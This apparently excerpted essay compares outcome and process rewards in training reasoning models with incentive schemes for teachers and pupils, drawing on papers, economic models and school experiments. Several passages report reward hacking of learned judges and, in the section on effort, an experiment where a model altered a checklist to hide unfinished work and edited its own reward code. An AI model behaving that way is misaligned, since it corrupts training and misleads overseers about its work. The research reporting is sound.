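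Developers can counter this by including more awkward problems. If they raise the share from 5% to 50%, the shortcut's success rate falls to 50%, and even the sound method that works 80% of the time beats it. The argument from large numbers therefore depends on the problems being varied, and it is much stronger when developers know which shortcuts to guard against.

### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence for this view is the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it with GRPO, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. They gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. They deliberately did not reward the content of the reasoning, because they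 suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per round for 10,400 rounds, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. When the researchers doubled the maximum response length after about 8,200 rounds, its response lengths and scores both jumped. This fits the claim that a model doesn't save effort unless the reward favors doing so, although using "wait" more often doesn't necessarily mean the model is doing more checking.

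The released model, DeepSeek-R1, later solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME. The exam took place after the model's training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score. The score is weaker evidence against shortcuts, because new AIME problems come from the same kind of source as the old ones.

The starting model seems to have mattered a lot. Guo and colleagues first tried two smaller models, which began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer and barely improved on the AIME. They say that the larger model had been trained on enough reasoning to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned some of its methods from them. To test this, they also trained a small mathematics model that predated the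 first reasoning models. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version of the same model, so OpenAI's answers can't be the whole explanation.

Guo and colleagues list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people can't label steps on a large scale.
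- A model trained against a learned judge will inevitably find ways to score well without reasoning well, which is a form of *reward hacking*. Retraining the judge to keep up takes more computing and complicates the training.

They agree that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs. But they found that in large-scale training the benefits were small compared with the extra computing.

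These reasons are weaker evidence against rewarding steps than they may seem. Guo and colleagues give no figures for the failed attempts, and they add that the approach might still work. Their point about reward hacking applies to any learned judge, and for reasoning tasks they avoided learned judges of outcomes too. The reward hacking they document involved a model trained to judge helpfulness from only the final summary of a response. The scores it gave kept rising while results on programming contests got worse.

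DeepSeek-R1 itself learned from more than answer checks. Guo and colleagues first trained it on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, and later added rewards for helpfulness and safety. Because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese, they also rewarded R1 for the share of words in its trace that were in the right language. That reward depends on the trace but doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

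### What developers have disclosed since

Ten months later, DeepSeek's own researchers were more critical of answer checks. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) said that the final answer does not reliably show whether the reasoning is correct. They said models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Many proofs also have no final number to check.

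So they trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and used its scores to reward a model for writing proofs. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing faults in the proof, so they trained another model to check that the faults were real. Using a lot of computation at test time, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The verifier gives one score to the whole proof, but this is still a process reward in the sense used here because the score depends on the steps. Guo and colleagues had avoided using this kind of learned judge for reasoning tasks.

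Other developers also use more than answer checks. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds something like a marking scheme in the technical reports on four Chinese models, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4's developers use one for tasks that are hard to check automatically. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and coherence. The survey warns that developers often document these practices only partly.

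OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed some of their methods by reporting mistakes. OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning traces directly during training, because a model might then learn to write misleading ones. It later found that it had sometimes graded traces by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that the graders were language models whose scores fed into the reward. The review adds that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing traces in 8% of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These reports don't show how much of either company's training relies on checking answers or what else the graders reward.

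### How much data outcome rewards need

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner doesn't need vastly more data when it gets a single mark for a long solution instead of a mark for each step. This holds even though a single mark doesn't show which step went wrong.

In their setting, the learner has a fixed set of past attempts. Each step of an attempt has a true score, and the outcome is the sum of those scores. Process supervision gives the learner every score, while outcome supervision gives it only the total. Their method finds step scores whose totals best match the observed totals, then trains on those scores as if they were the true ones.

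Suppose a task has two steps. The first can be A or A′, and the second can be B or B′. The data contain three kinds of attempt:

| Steps | Total |
|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.0 |
| A′, then B | 0.6 |
| A, then B′ | 0.7 |

Switching from A to A′ lowers the score by 0.4, and switching from B to B′ lowers it by 0.3. So A′ followed by B′ must score 0.3, although nobody has tried that combination. The data need to cover each step, but not every combination of steps.

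This also deals with lucky answers, provided the data include enough attempts that make one of the mistakes without the other.

The theorem measures coverage with a number $C$. To find it, take the behaviour the learner wants to evaluate and ask how much more often it takes each step, in each situation, than the behaviour that produced the data. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. With high probability, the error in estimating the behaviour's average outcome is at most about

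$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of attempts in the data, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of scoring rules the learner considers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The true scoring rule has to be among those considered.

For a fixed error, the number of attempts needed grows with $H^3 C$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight if $C$ stays the same. The number of possible solutions grows much faster. If a task has ten steps with two options each and past attempts chose at random, any one complete solution appears about once in 1,024 attempts, and with 20 steps about once in a million. But any one option at a given step still appears in half the data, so $C$ is at most 2. Methods that learn from step scores also need this step-level coverage. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision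 is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors like $H^3$, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

For language models, the weak point is coverage. The example with A and B works only if B is the same step whether A or A′ came before it. When a model writes text, its situation includes everything it has written so far, so B after A is a different step from B after A′. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that if each token counts as a step, covering the steps essentially means covering whole solutions. In the ten-step example, $C$ would return to 1,024. A network may well treat similar situations alike, but the bound doesn't account for this.

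The assumption that outcomes are sums of step scores is also awkward, because a proof fails if one step fails, however good the others are. Pass-or-fail marks fit the assumption only if every step before the last scores zero. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) extends the theory to outcomes that combine steps in other ways and shows when learning remains feasible.

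The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, whereas RLVR produces new attempts as the model learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for that case, which needs a reasonable amount of data under a similar coverage condition. But the paper also shows that outcome rewards sometimes need far more attempts than process rewards, even in theory. It constructs a task with only two steps in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, but only roughly with the square of that number if each step is rewarded.

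The theorem's biggest omission, for the comparison with classrooms, is that its only measure of behaviour is the outcome. By that measure, a shortcut that always gives the right answer on the training problems is as good as the concept. The theorem covers how much data it takes to learn to answer problems of that kind correctly, and it guarantees nothing about other kinds.

Some experiments support the idea that learners can work out step scores from outcomes. Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained on answers agreed well with human marks for steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on outcomes also improved several families of models on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in worked solutions. The gains were steadier for a model that already tended to check step by step, which again suggests that the model's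 starting point matters.

### Step rewards that change only the speed of learning

Even if rewarding answers is eventually enough, rewarding steps as well might help a model learn faster. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards a trainer can add without changing which behaviour is best.

The trainer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, for how promising it looks. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. With no discount on later rewards, $\gamma$ is 1 and each step earns the change in potential. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

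$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When the extra rewards for an attempt are added up, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the trainer also has to set the potential of every finished attempt to zero. The extra rewards then always add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. All attempts at a problem start from the same situation, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for each of them. Every attempt's total therefore falls by the same amount, and the best behaviour stays the best. The same cancellation works when rewards are discounted.

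Suppose a marker estimates the chance that a three-line solution will reach the correct answer, and the trainer uses this estimate as the potential. The estimate starts at 0.4.

| Attempt | Potential at the start and after each line | Extra rewards | Reward for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 0 | +0.2, +0.3, −0.9 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mistake in line 2 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | +0.2, −0.5, −0.1 | 0 | −0.4 |
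| Mistakes in lines 1 and 3 cancel | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | −0.3, 0, −0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The marker takes off 0.3 for the first mistake in the lucky attempt, but both attempts still end with the same total reward. The sound attempt loses at the end what it gained along the way. The totals would be equal even if the marker's estimates were nonsense.

In basic GRPO, which compares only the totals, these extra rewards make no difference, because subtracting the group's mean removes the constant. They can help a method that gives credit to each step separately, since the −0.5 arrives at the step with the mistake. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several such methods, adding the rewards produces the same updates as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each step is. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026)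 warns that a poor choice of potential can slow learning arbitrarily, even though the best behaviour hasn't changed.

This explains another result from Jia and colleagues, who prove that rewarding each step for how much it improves on the model's usual prospects at that point leaves the best behaviour unchanged. When a model writes text, that improvement equals the original reward plus a change in potential. Developers often estimate how promising a step is by having a model finish the solution several times from there and counting the right answers. Rewarding the estimate itself can go wrong, because the model is rewarded again for every line it writes in a promising position. Five pointless lines, each with an estimate of 0.9, would earn a total reward of 4.5, compared with 1 for a right answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that repeated bonuses can favour long attempts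 or delay finishing.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the trainer knows more about the task, adding any other kind of step reward may change which behaviour is best. The condition is looser for a particular task. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), step rewards don't steer the model away from right answers if every choice that earns the highest total step reward is also among the best choices for the outcome.

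Supporters of answer rewards can use this to argue that many step rewards are unnecessary, since they only speed up learning that would happen anyway with enough attempts. But it also shows that critics who want to use step rewards to penalise lucky answers have to change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the trainer lets finished solutions keep the marker's estimate instead of setting it to zero, and the marker gives the sound solution 0.95 and the lucky one 0.1. Their totals become 1.55 and 0.7, so the sound solution now earns more, but which solution is rewarded most now depends heavily on how good the marker is.

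## The view that the measure matters more than where the reward is attached

The third view starts from this dependence on the marker. Developers can't observe understanding, so they use a right answer or a sound line of working as a stand-in for it. A pupil can memorise the sentence "first find a common denominator" as easily as the fact that 1/2 + 1/3 is 5/6. On this view, what matters is how closely the stand-in follows understanding once training pushes a learner to score well on it.

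### One measure for several tasks

Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in connection with pay. One of the main examples in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is a dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and drill the basic skills that standardised exams cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that when a job has several parts, a bonus also shifts workers' attention from one part to another.

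They proved that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, using the example of a builder. The customer can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care over details. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between the two. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then makes the builder put all of that work into finishing on time. If the job is worthless without some care, the customer should pay no bonus.

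The economist George Baker, in papers from 1992 and 2002, developed a version in which the bonus distorts effort to varying degrees. Suppose a pupil can put effort $a_1$ into practising a routine that produces answers and effort $a_2$ into working out why the routine works. Both are measured relative to what the pupil would do without a reward, so a negative number means doing less than that. The burden on the pupil is $\frac{1}{2}(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$, half the squared length of the vector $a$. The teacher wants $f \cdot a = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$ to be large, but can reward only a measure, $g \cdot a = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$, at a bonus rate $b$.

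The pupil chooses the effort that maximises $b\,(g \cdot a) - \frac{1}{2}|a|^2$, which is $a = bg$. The effort therefore points in the direction of the measure, whatever the teacher wanted. After subtracting the cost of the effort, the overall gain is

$$f \cdot a - \tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2 = b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|g|^2$$

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works out the best bonus rate, $b = (f \cdot g)/|g|^2$. At that rate the gain is $(f \cdot g)^2/(2|g|^2)$. If the teacher could reward the goal itself, the gain would be $|f|^2/2$. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the possible gain that the measure achieves, a result that Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives by building on Baker:

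$$\text{share} = \frac{(f \cdot g)^2}{|f|^2\,|g|^2} = \cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$. Suppose that the teacher values both tasks equally, so $f = (1, 1)$, and can choose from three measures:

| Measure | $g$ | Best bonus rate | Pupil's effort | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 50% |
| Good marking of steps | (1, 0.5) | 1.2 | (1.2, 0.6) | 90% |
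| Marking of steps that rewards display | (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2) | 10% |

The third measure could describe a marker who insists on one approved layout and takes marks off pupils who understand enough to find another route. Working on understanding then lowers pupils' scores, so they do less of it than they would with no reward. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the case for the third view, since rewarding steps can be much better or much worse than rewarding answers, depending on how the steps are measured.

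Even the 10% depends on the teacher knowing how bad the measure is and setting a low bonus. If the teacher mistook the measure for good marking and set the bonus at 1.2, the gain would be $1.2 \times 0.5 - \frac{1}{2} \times 1.44 \times 1.25 = -0.3$, which is worse than giving no reward.

The squared cosine formula holds only if effort on one task doesn't change the cost of effort on the other. Budde gives a more general formula for cases where it does. If practising the routine makes it easier to see why it works, so that the total cost falls by $\frac{1}{2}a_1a_2$, the share for rewarding answers rises from 50% to 75%. If the two tasks compete and the cost rises by the same amount, the share falls to 25%. The harm from rewarding answers therefore depends partly on how people learn. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly concluded that the case for rewarding teachers for basic skills is stronger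 when teaching those skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

Gibbons passes on Baker's warning against choosing a measure because it correlates with the goal. A company's earnings and share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle, but a manager whose pay depends on earnings may still neglect the long run. Test scores may likewise track understanding well until pay depends on them. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, repeat Baker's example of a school system that tests its pupils but leaves the scores out of teachers' pay, because teachers would otherwise *teach to the test*, raising scores without improving education. They add that leaving scores out of pay may not be enough, since teachers may still expect good scores to bring later pay rises.

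The same distinction applies to reward models. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose among finished solutions, a task that depends on how well the scores correlate with correctness. Using a reward in training is a harder test, because the scores have to stay correlated with correctness as the solver adapts to them.

### What effort could cost a model

Effort takes up a teacher's or pupil's time and energy. The equivalent is less obvious for a language model, which doesn't get tired and, under a plain outcome reward, isn't penalized for writing a longer trace.

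The closest match is probably GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. For small changes to the model, this penalty grows roughly with the square of the change, as the economists' cost does. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, training settles at a change of about $g/\beta$, so $1/\beta$ acts as the bonus rate. Scaling up the rewards wouldn't have the same effect as raising $1/\beta$, because GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, so doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

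The measures can also be compared without a penalty, using a single small update of fixed size in the direction of $g$. This update makes $\cos\theta$ times as much progress towards the goal as the best update of that size. For the three measures, $\cos\theta$ is 71%, 95% and 32%, which puts them in the same order.

The translation is inexact in two other ways. A teacher's exhaustion is a real loss and belongs in the total, but drift from a reference copy is not in itself a loss to anybody, so the 50% is not a share of what a developer would call profit. A teacher knows that both tasks exist and can switch between them at will, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen methods that appear in the model's attempts.

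The model also treats $f$ and $g$ as constants, but a measure may be well aligned at first and badly aligned later, once training has used up the legitimate ways of raising the score. The helpfulness judge that DeepSeek's researchers described behaved like this.

Finally, the economists assume that the learner cannot alter the measure. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an experiment in which this assumption failed. Researchers rewarded a model for flattering users and then for more serious cheating, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. When they gave it access to a copy of its own code, it changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. The setting was artificial, and the researchers had told the model that it was in training. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a human case, a South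 Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

### Schools rewarded for test scores

Several studies have looked at what happens when teachers or schools gain from higher test scores. Here the teacher, rather than the pupil, corresponds to the model in training, and the pupils' exam papers are the output that earns the reward.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, evaluated a prize scheme in western Kenya. A charity offered it for two years to 50 schools chosen at random from 100. If a school's pupils did well on the district exams, or improved enough, its teachers won gifts such as a suit or a tea set, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. To stop teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the scheme gave absent pupils 15 marks out of 100 in most subjects, less than the roughly 25 a pupil could expect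 from guessing.

In the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22σ higher on the formula that decided the prizes. About two thirds of that gain came from getting more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exams. Scores on the exams rose by 0.14σ. On separate exams that didn't count towards the prizes, the difference was about zero. Teachers came to school no more often than before and set no more homework, although three quarters of them said they had set more. Headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions, and pupils gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. The advantage on the prize formula disappeared the year after the scheme ended.

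This is only tentative evidence of teaching to the test. The estimates are imprecise enough that the gap between the rewarded and unrewarded exams could be due to chance. The unrewarded exams also had a different format that year, mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, so the result may partly reflect practice with multiple choice.

In 1996–97, Chicago's public schools began to hold back pupils who failed a test in reading and maths, and to put low-scoring schools on probation. Brian Jacob, in *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (2005), found that scores on this test rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other cities in the Midwest. But younger pupils did no better on a state test that had no such consequences. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the rewarded test and from greater effort by pupils. Schools also placed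 more pupils in special education and shifted attention away from science and social studies. The study was not a randomised trial, and it can't isolate how teachers responded, because pupils faced penalties as well as schools.

The results from India were much better. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) compared 200 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh whose teachers could earn bonuses with 100 whose teachers couldn't. In the first year, teachers received 500 rupees for every percentage point that average maths and language scores rose beyond the first five. A typical salary was about 8,000 rupees a month. The bonus depended on the scores of a teacher's own pupils in half of the bonus schools, and on the whole school's scores in the other half.

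The tests contained "mechanical" questions, which followed the format of textbook exercises, and "conceptual" questions, which tested the same knowledge in an unfamiliar way and so were close to a transfer test. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27σ ahead in maths and 0.17σ ahead in language, and they did better on both kinds of question. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus.

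The result in the unrewarded subjects is more informative than the result on conceptual questions. Those questions made up about 30% of the rewarded tests, so teachers had a direct reason to prepare pupils for them, but the bonus formula gave teachers no reason to improve science. The science gain could have come from better reading rather than better science teaching, but either way it extended beyond the rewarded tests.

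Muralidharan and Sundararaman explain their results with a version of the model of $f$ and $g$. They argue that a bonus does less harm where teachers do little to begin with, because extra effort can outweigh the distortion. On a typical day, a quarter of Indian teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. In the experiment, the bonuses did not improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more. But low effort can't be the whole explanation, since about 20% of teachers in the Kenyan schools were also absent.

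The measures also differed. The Indian bonus rose steadily with the average score, so teachers had no pass mark to aim at. Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute many of the harmful effects in Chicago to such targets, which encourage teachers to concentrate on pupils close to the threshold. In the first year in India, a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no improvement. Outside teams ran the tests, and fewer than half of the questions were multiple choice. Each of these choices removed an easy way to raise the score. This fits the third view, but the countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

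An experiment in western China isolates the effect of the measure better. Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2015), in *Pay by Design*, randomly assigned 216 primary schools to a control group or to one of three contests for maths teachers. All the contests used the same exams and the same range of prizes, which went up to one or two months' salary. They differed only in how the pupils' scores became a score for the teacher:

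| What the teacher's rank depended on | Effect on pupils' achievement |
|---|---|
| The class's average score at the end of the year | No significant gain |
| The class's average improvement over the year | No significant gain |
| How each pupil ranked against pupils who had started at a similar level | +0.13σ to +0.15σ |

Under the third scheme, teachers also covered more of the curriculum, and pupils were more likely to answer difficult questions correctly. The scheme worked for both strong and weak pupils, although the gain was clear only with the larger prizes. These results come from a preliminary draft.

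So changing only how the reward is calculated, while still attaching it to results, can determine whether a scheme works. This supports the claim that the measure matters, but it doesn't establish that the measure matters *more* than where the reward is attached, because all four studies rewarded results and none had a group of teachers paid for how they taught.

### Proofs that a machine checks

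In one area of mathematics, the choice between rewarding answers and rewarding steps almost disappears. Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the rules, and rejects the whole proof if one of them doesn't. If $v_i$ is 1 when step $i$ is valid and 0 when it isn't, the reward for a proof with $n$ steps is

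$$R = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_n$$

Checking a proof in Lean gives a single pass or fail, which is as convenient as checking an answer, but two mistakes can't cancel out. If each line of the lucky solution to the Bolton problem had to be proved in Lean, the solution would fail at the claim that a third of 15 is 15. Lean's kernel also applies fixed rules, so persuasive writing has no effect on it, whereas it might influence the trained verifiers that developers use for proofs in ordinary language.

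Models can now produce such proofs for research problems. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle solved a problem of Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. They produced a proof in Lean, which Nat Sothanaphan translated into ordinary mathematical writing in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

The kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. In this case, Erdős had misstated the problem, and mathematicians first had to reconstruct the question he probably meant. Lean would also have accepted a valid proof of the misstated version. Smaller mistakes can cause the same mismatch. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a developer who forgets this may reward a model for proving something other than the intended theorem.

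Even when the statement is right, a valid proof doesn't show what the model has learned. For example, there are at least two ways to prove that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 99. One proof factors $n^2 + n$ as $n(n+1)$ and uses the fact that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. Another checks all hundred cases in Lean. Both are valid and earn the same reward, but only the first explains why the claim is true and still works without the limit of 99.

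A developer could remove the limit so that checking cases no longer succeeds. A model might still find a proof by trying Lean's ready-made commands until one worked, or by reproducing a proof from its training data. The kernel checks the proof, not how the model found it. To learn whether the model had grasped the idea about consecutive numbers, the developer would need a transfer test, with problems such as proving that $n^3 - n$ is always divisible by 3. That expression is the product of three consecutive numbers, $n-1$, $n$ and $n+1$, one of which must be a multiple of 3.

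## Do rewards for results make students' learning shallow?

The claim that rewarding results makes learning shallow can mean that rewards make pupils less interested in the work, that pupils who aim for a good score study less deeply than those who aim to understand, or that pupils can solve hundreds of problems and still keep their misconceptions. Each could be true without the others. A bored pupil, for example, may still understand fractions perfectly well. Psychologists have run more than a hundred experiments on interest, but hardly any of these measured understanding. There are fewer experiments on how deeply pupils study, but they are more relevant to this section's question.

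### Prizes and interest

The best-known experiment took place in a nursery school. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, picked children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens and had each of them draw for a few minutes. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom and watched who used them. The children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with about 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the surprise.

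So the certificate did harm only when the children expected it. Lepper and colleagues explained that a child who enjoys drawing, and also draws for a certificate, has more reasons to draw than she needs. She may later conclude that she draws for the prize, and then she has less reason to draw once there is no prize. A child who gets a surprise certificate can't explain her drawing that way, because she didn't know about the certificate when she drew.

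*Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) defends a different account, cognitive evaluation theory, which assumes that people need to feel competent and to feel that their actions are their own. According to the theory, a reward reduces interest to the extent that it feels *controlling* (a way of getting somebody to do something) and raises interest to the extent that it feels *informative* (a sign that they did it well).

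In five experiments that compared styles of praise, praise given as information increased later interest by 0.66σ, and praise given in a pressuring way reduced it by 0.44σ. The difference did not involve a prize, so it fits the explanation based on control better than the one based on what the child thinks she was working for.

Deci and colleagues had published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in 1999. It covered 128 experiments, and 101 of them used a test like the one with the pens. Once the reward had ended, researchers left people free to continue with the task or do something else, and recorded what they did. The size of an effect is

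$$d = \frac{\text{rewarded group's average} - \text{unrewarded group's average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If unrewarded children drew for an average of 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, an effect of −0.40σ would mean that rewarded children drew for an average of 8 minutes.

| What earned the reward | Example | Effect on free-time activity |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for doing well | "You did better than most" | +0.33σ |
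| Nothing, because the prize was a surprise | Surprise certificate | +0.01σ (not significant) |
| Something other than the task | Payment for turning up | −0.14σ (not significant) |
| Working on the task | Promised certificate for drawing | −0.40σ |
| Finishing the task | $1 for each puzzle completed in time | −0.44σ |
| Doing the task well | $3 for having done well | −0.28σ |

The 1999 article gives −0.36σ for finishing the task. The later figure leaves out one outlying study.

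The table is weak evidence against rewarding results, though people often cite these experiments for that purpose. A reward just for working on the task did about as much harm as a reward for finishing it, and a reward for doing well did somewhat less. A child could earn Lepper and colleagues' certificate with any drawing, so it wasn't a reward for results. On these figures, a teacher who wanted to protect pupils' interest would have no reason to switch from rewarding right answers to rewarding participation.

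In most experiments on rewards for doing well, however, the researchers told everybody that they had succeeded. In six comparisons, some people received less than the full reward, as they would at school, and the effect was −0.88σ, the largest in the analysis. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile of the unrewarded group to about the 19th. Deci and colleagues conclude that most experiments greatly understate the harm that rewards for performance do in real life.

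However, the unrewarded people in those six comparisons heard nothing about how they had done. The −0.88σ therefore combines the effect of a reward with the effect of learning that you did badly. In three other studies, the unrewarded people also learned that they had done badly, and the reward made no significant difference. The bad news may be what puts people off. This distinction matters less in practice for a school, because pupils who get low marks almost always find out, but it does matter for judging whether the reward itself does the damage.

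The harm also depends on the task. Thirteen studies included both an interesting task and a dull one. In those that measured free-time activity, tangible rewards reduced it by 0.68σ on the interesting tasks, while the estimated effect on the dull tasks was +0.18σ and not significantly different from zero. Deci and colleagues' explanation is that people have little interest in a dull task to lose. How much rewards crowd out interest in maths homework therefore depends on how many pupils enjoyed it to begin with.

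When rewards reduce people's interest in a task they already found interesting, the loss seems to last. In studies of children, it was at least as large a week or more after the reward as immediately afterwards. People's reports of their interest changed much less than their behaviour, and the average effect of tangible rewards on reported interest was only −0.07σ.

### The dispute over rewards for doing well

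Judy Cameron and David Pierce, psychologists at the University of Alberta, reached almost the opposite conclusion from many of the same experiments. *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996) defends their earlier meta-analysis of about 100 studies, which found a negative effect only when people were promised a tangible reward regardless of how well they did. Pupils rewarded that way would like their schoolwork as much as other pupils, but might spend slightly less free time on it. Cameron and Pierce advised teachers to offer rewards for solving problems, completing work or reaching a set standard. If they are right, rewarding results is one way to avoid crowding out.

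Deci and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes. They say that Cameron and Pierce mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, left out unpublished dissertations and discarded about 20% of the effects as outliers, while Deci and colleagues discarded about 4% in their own analysis. They also dispute how Cameron and Pierce classified the studies. In one experiment, people earned $1.50 for each puzzle they solved, which seems to be a reward for results. According to Deci and colleagues, Cameron and Pierce counted it as a reward for merely working on the task. Misclassifying a study like this would attribute any harm it found to the one type of reward that Cameron and Pierce consider harmful.

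Cameron and Pierce had made a similar complaint about a 1995 meta-analysis by Tang and Hall, which found from seven studies that rewards for performance reduced how much people did the task in their free time. They said six of the seven studies had rewarded people for doing the task, whether or not they did it well. Much of the disagreement is over which experiments count as rewarding results.

Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, ran a new analysis that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. They again found that expected, tangible rewards harmed intrinsic motivation on interesting tasks when the rewards were only loosely tied to performance. Rewards closely tied to performance either increased interest or left it unchanged. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*,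 replied that the new analysis seemed to repeat the same types of errors.

The two camps agree that promising people a prize for taking part in something they enjoy tends to make them do it less later. The evidence for this is good because it comes from experiments that compared them with people who got no reward. The camps disagree most about rewards for doing well, which are the closest to school marks and to the outcome rewards used to train models.

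*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that virtually all of these experiments tested how long people persisted at simple tasks, such as puzzles or drawing, so neither camp was measuring depth of learning. Drawing less doesn't mean a child has become worse at drawing, though it could lead to that over time.

### Rewards and the quality of schoolwork

In *Peers or Parents?*, Wagner and Riener (2015) ran an experiment closer to ordinary schoolwork. They gave a multiple-choice maths test to 2,113 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils in German schools. Some could earn a medal, awarded in front of the class, for improving on their past performance. Others could earn a letter of praise to their parents, and a third group chose their reward in advance. In the academically selective schools, pupils offered the medal or the letter did worse than pupils offered nothing. Letting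 pupils choose offset this loss. In the other schools, the rewards had no significant effect on scores.

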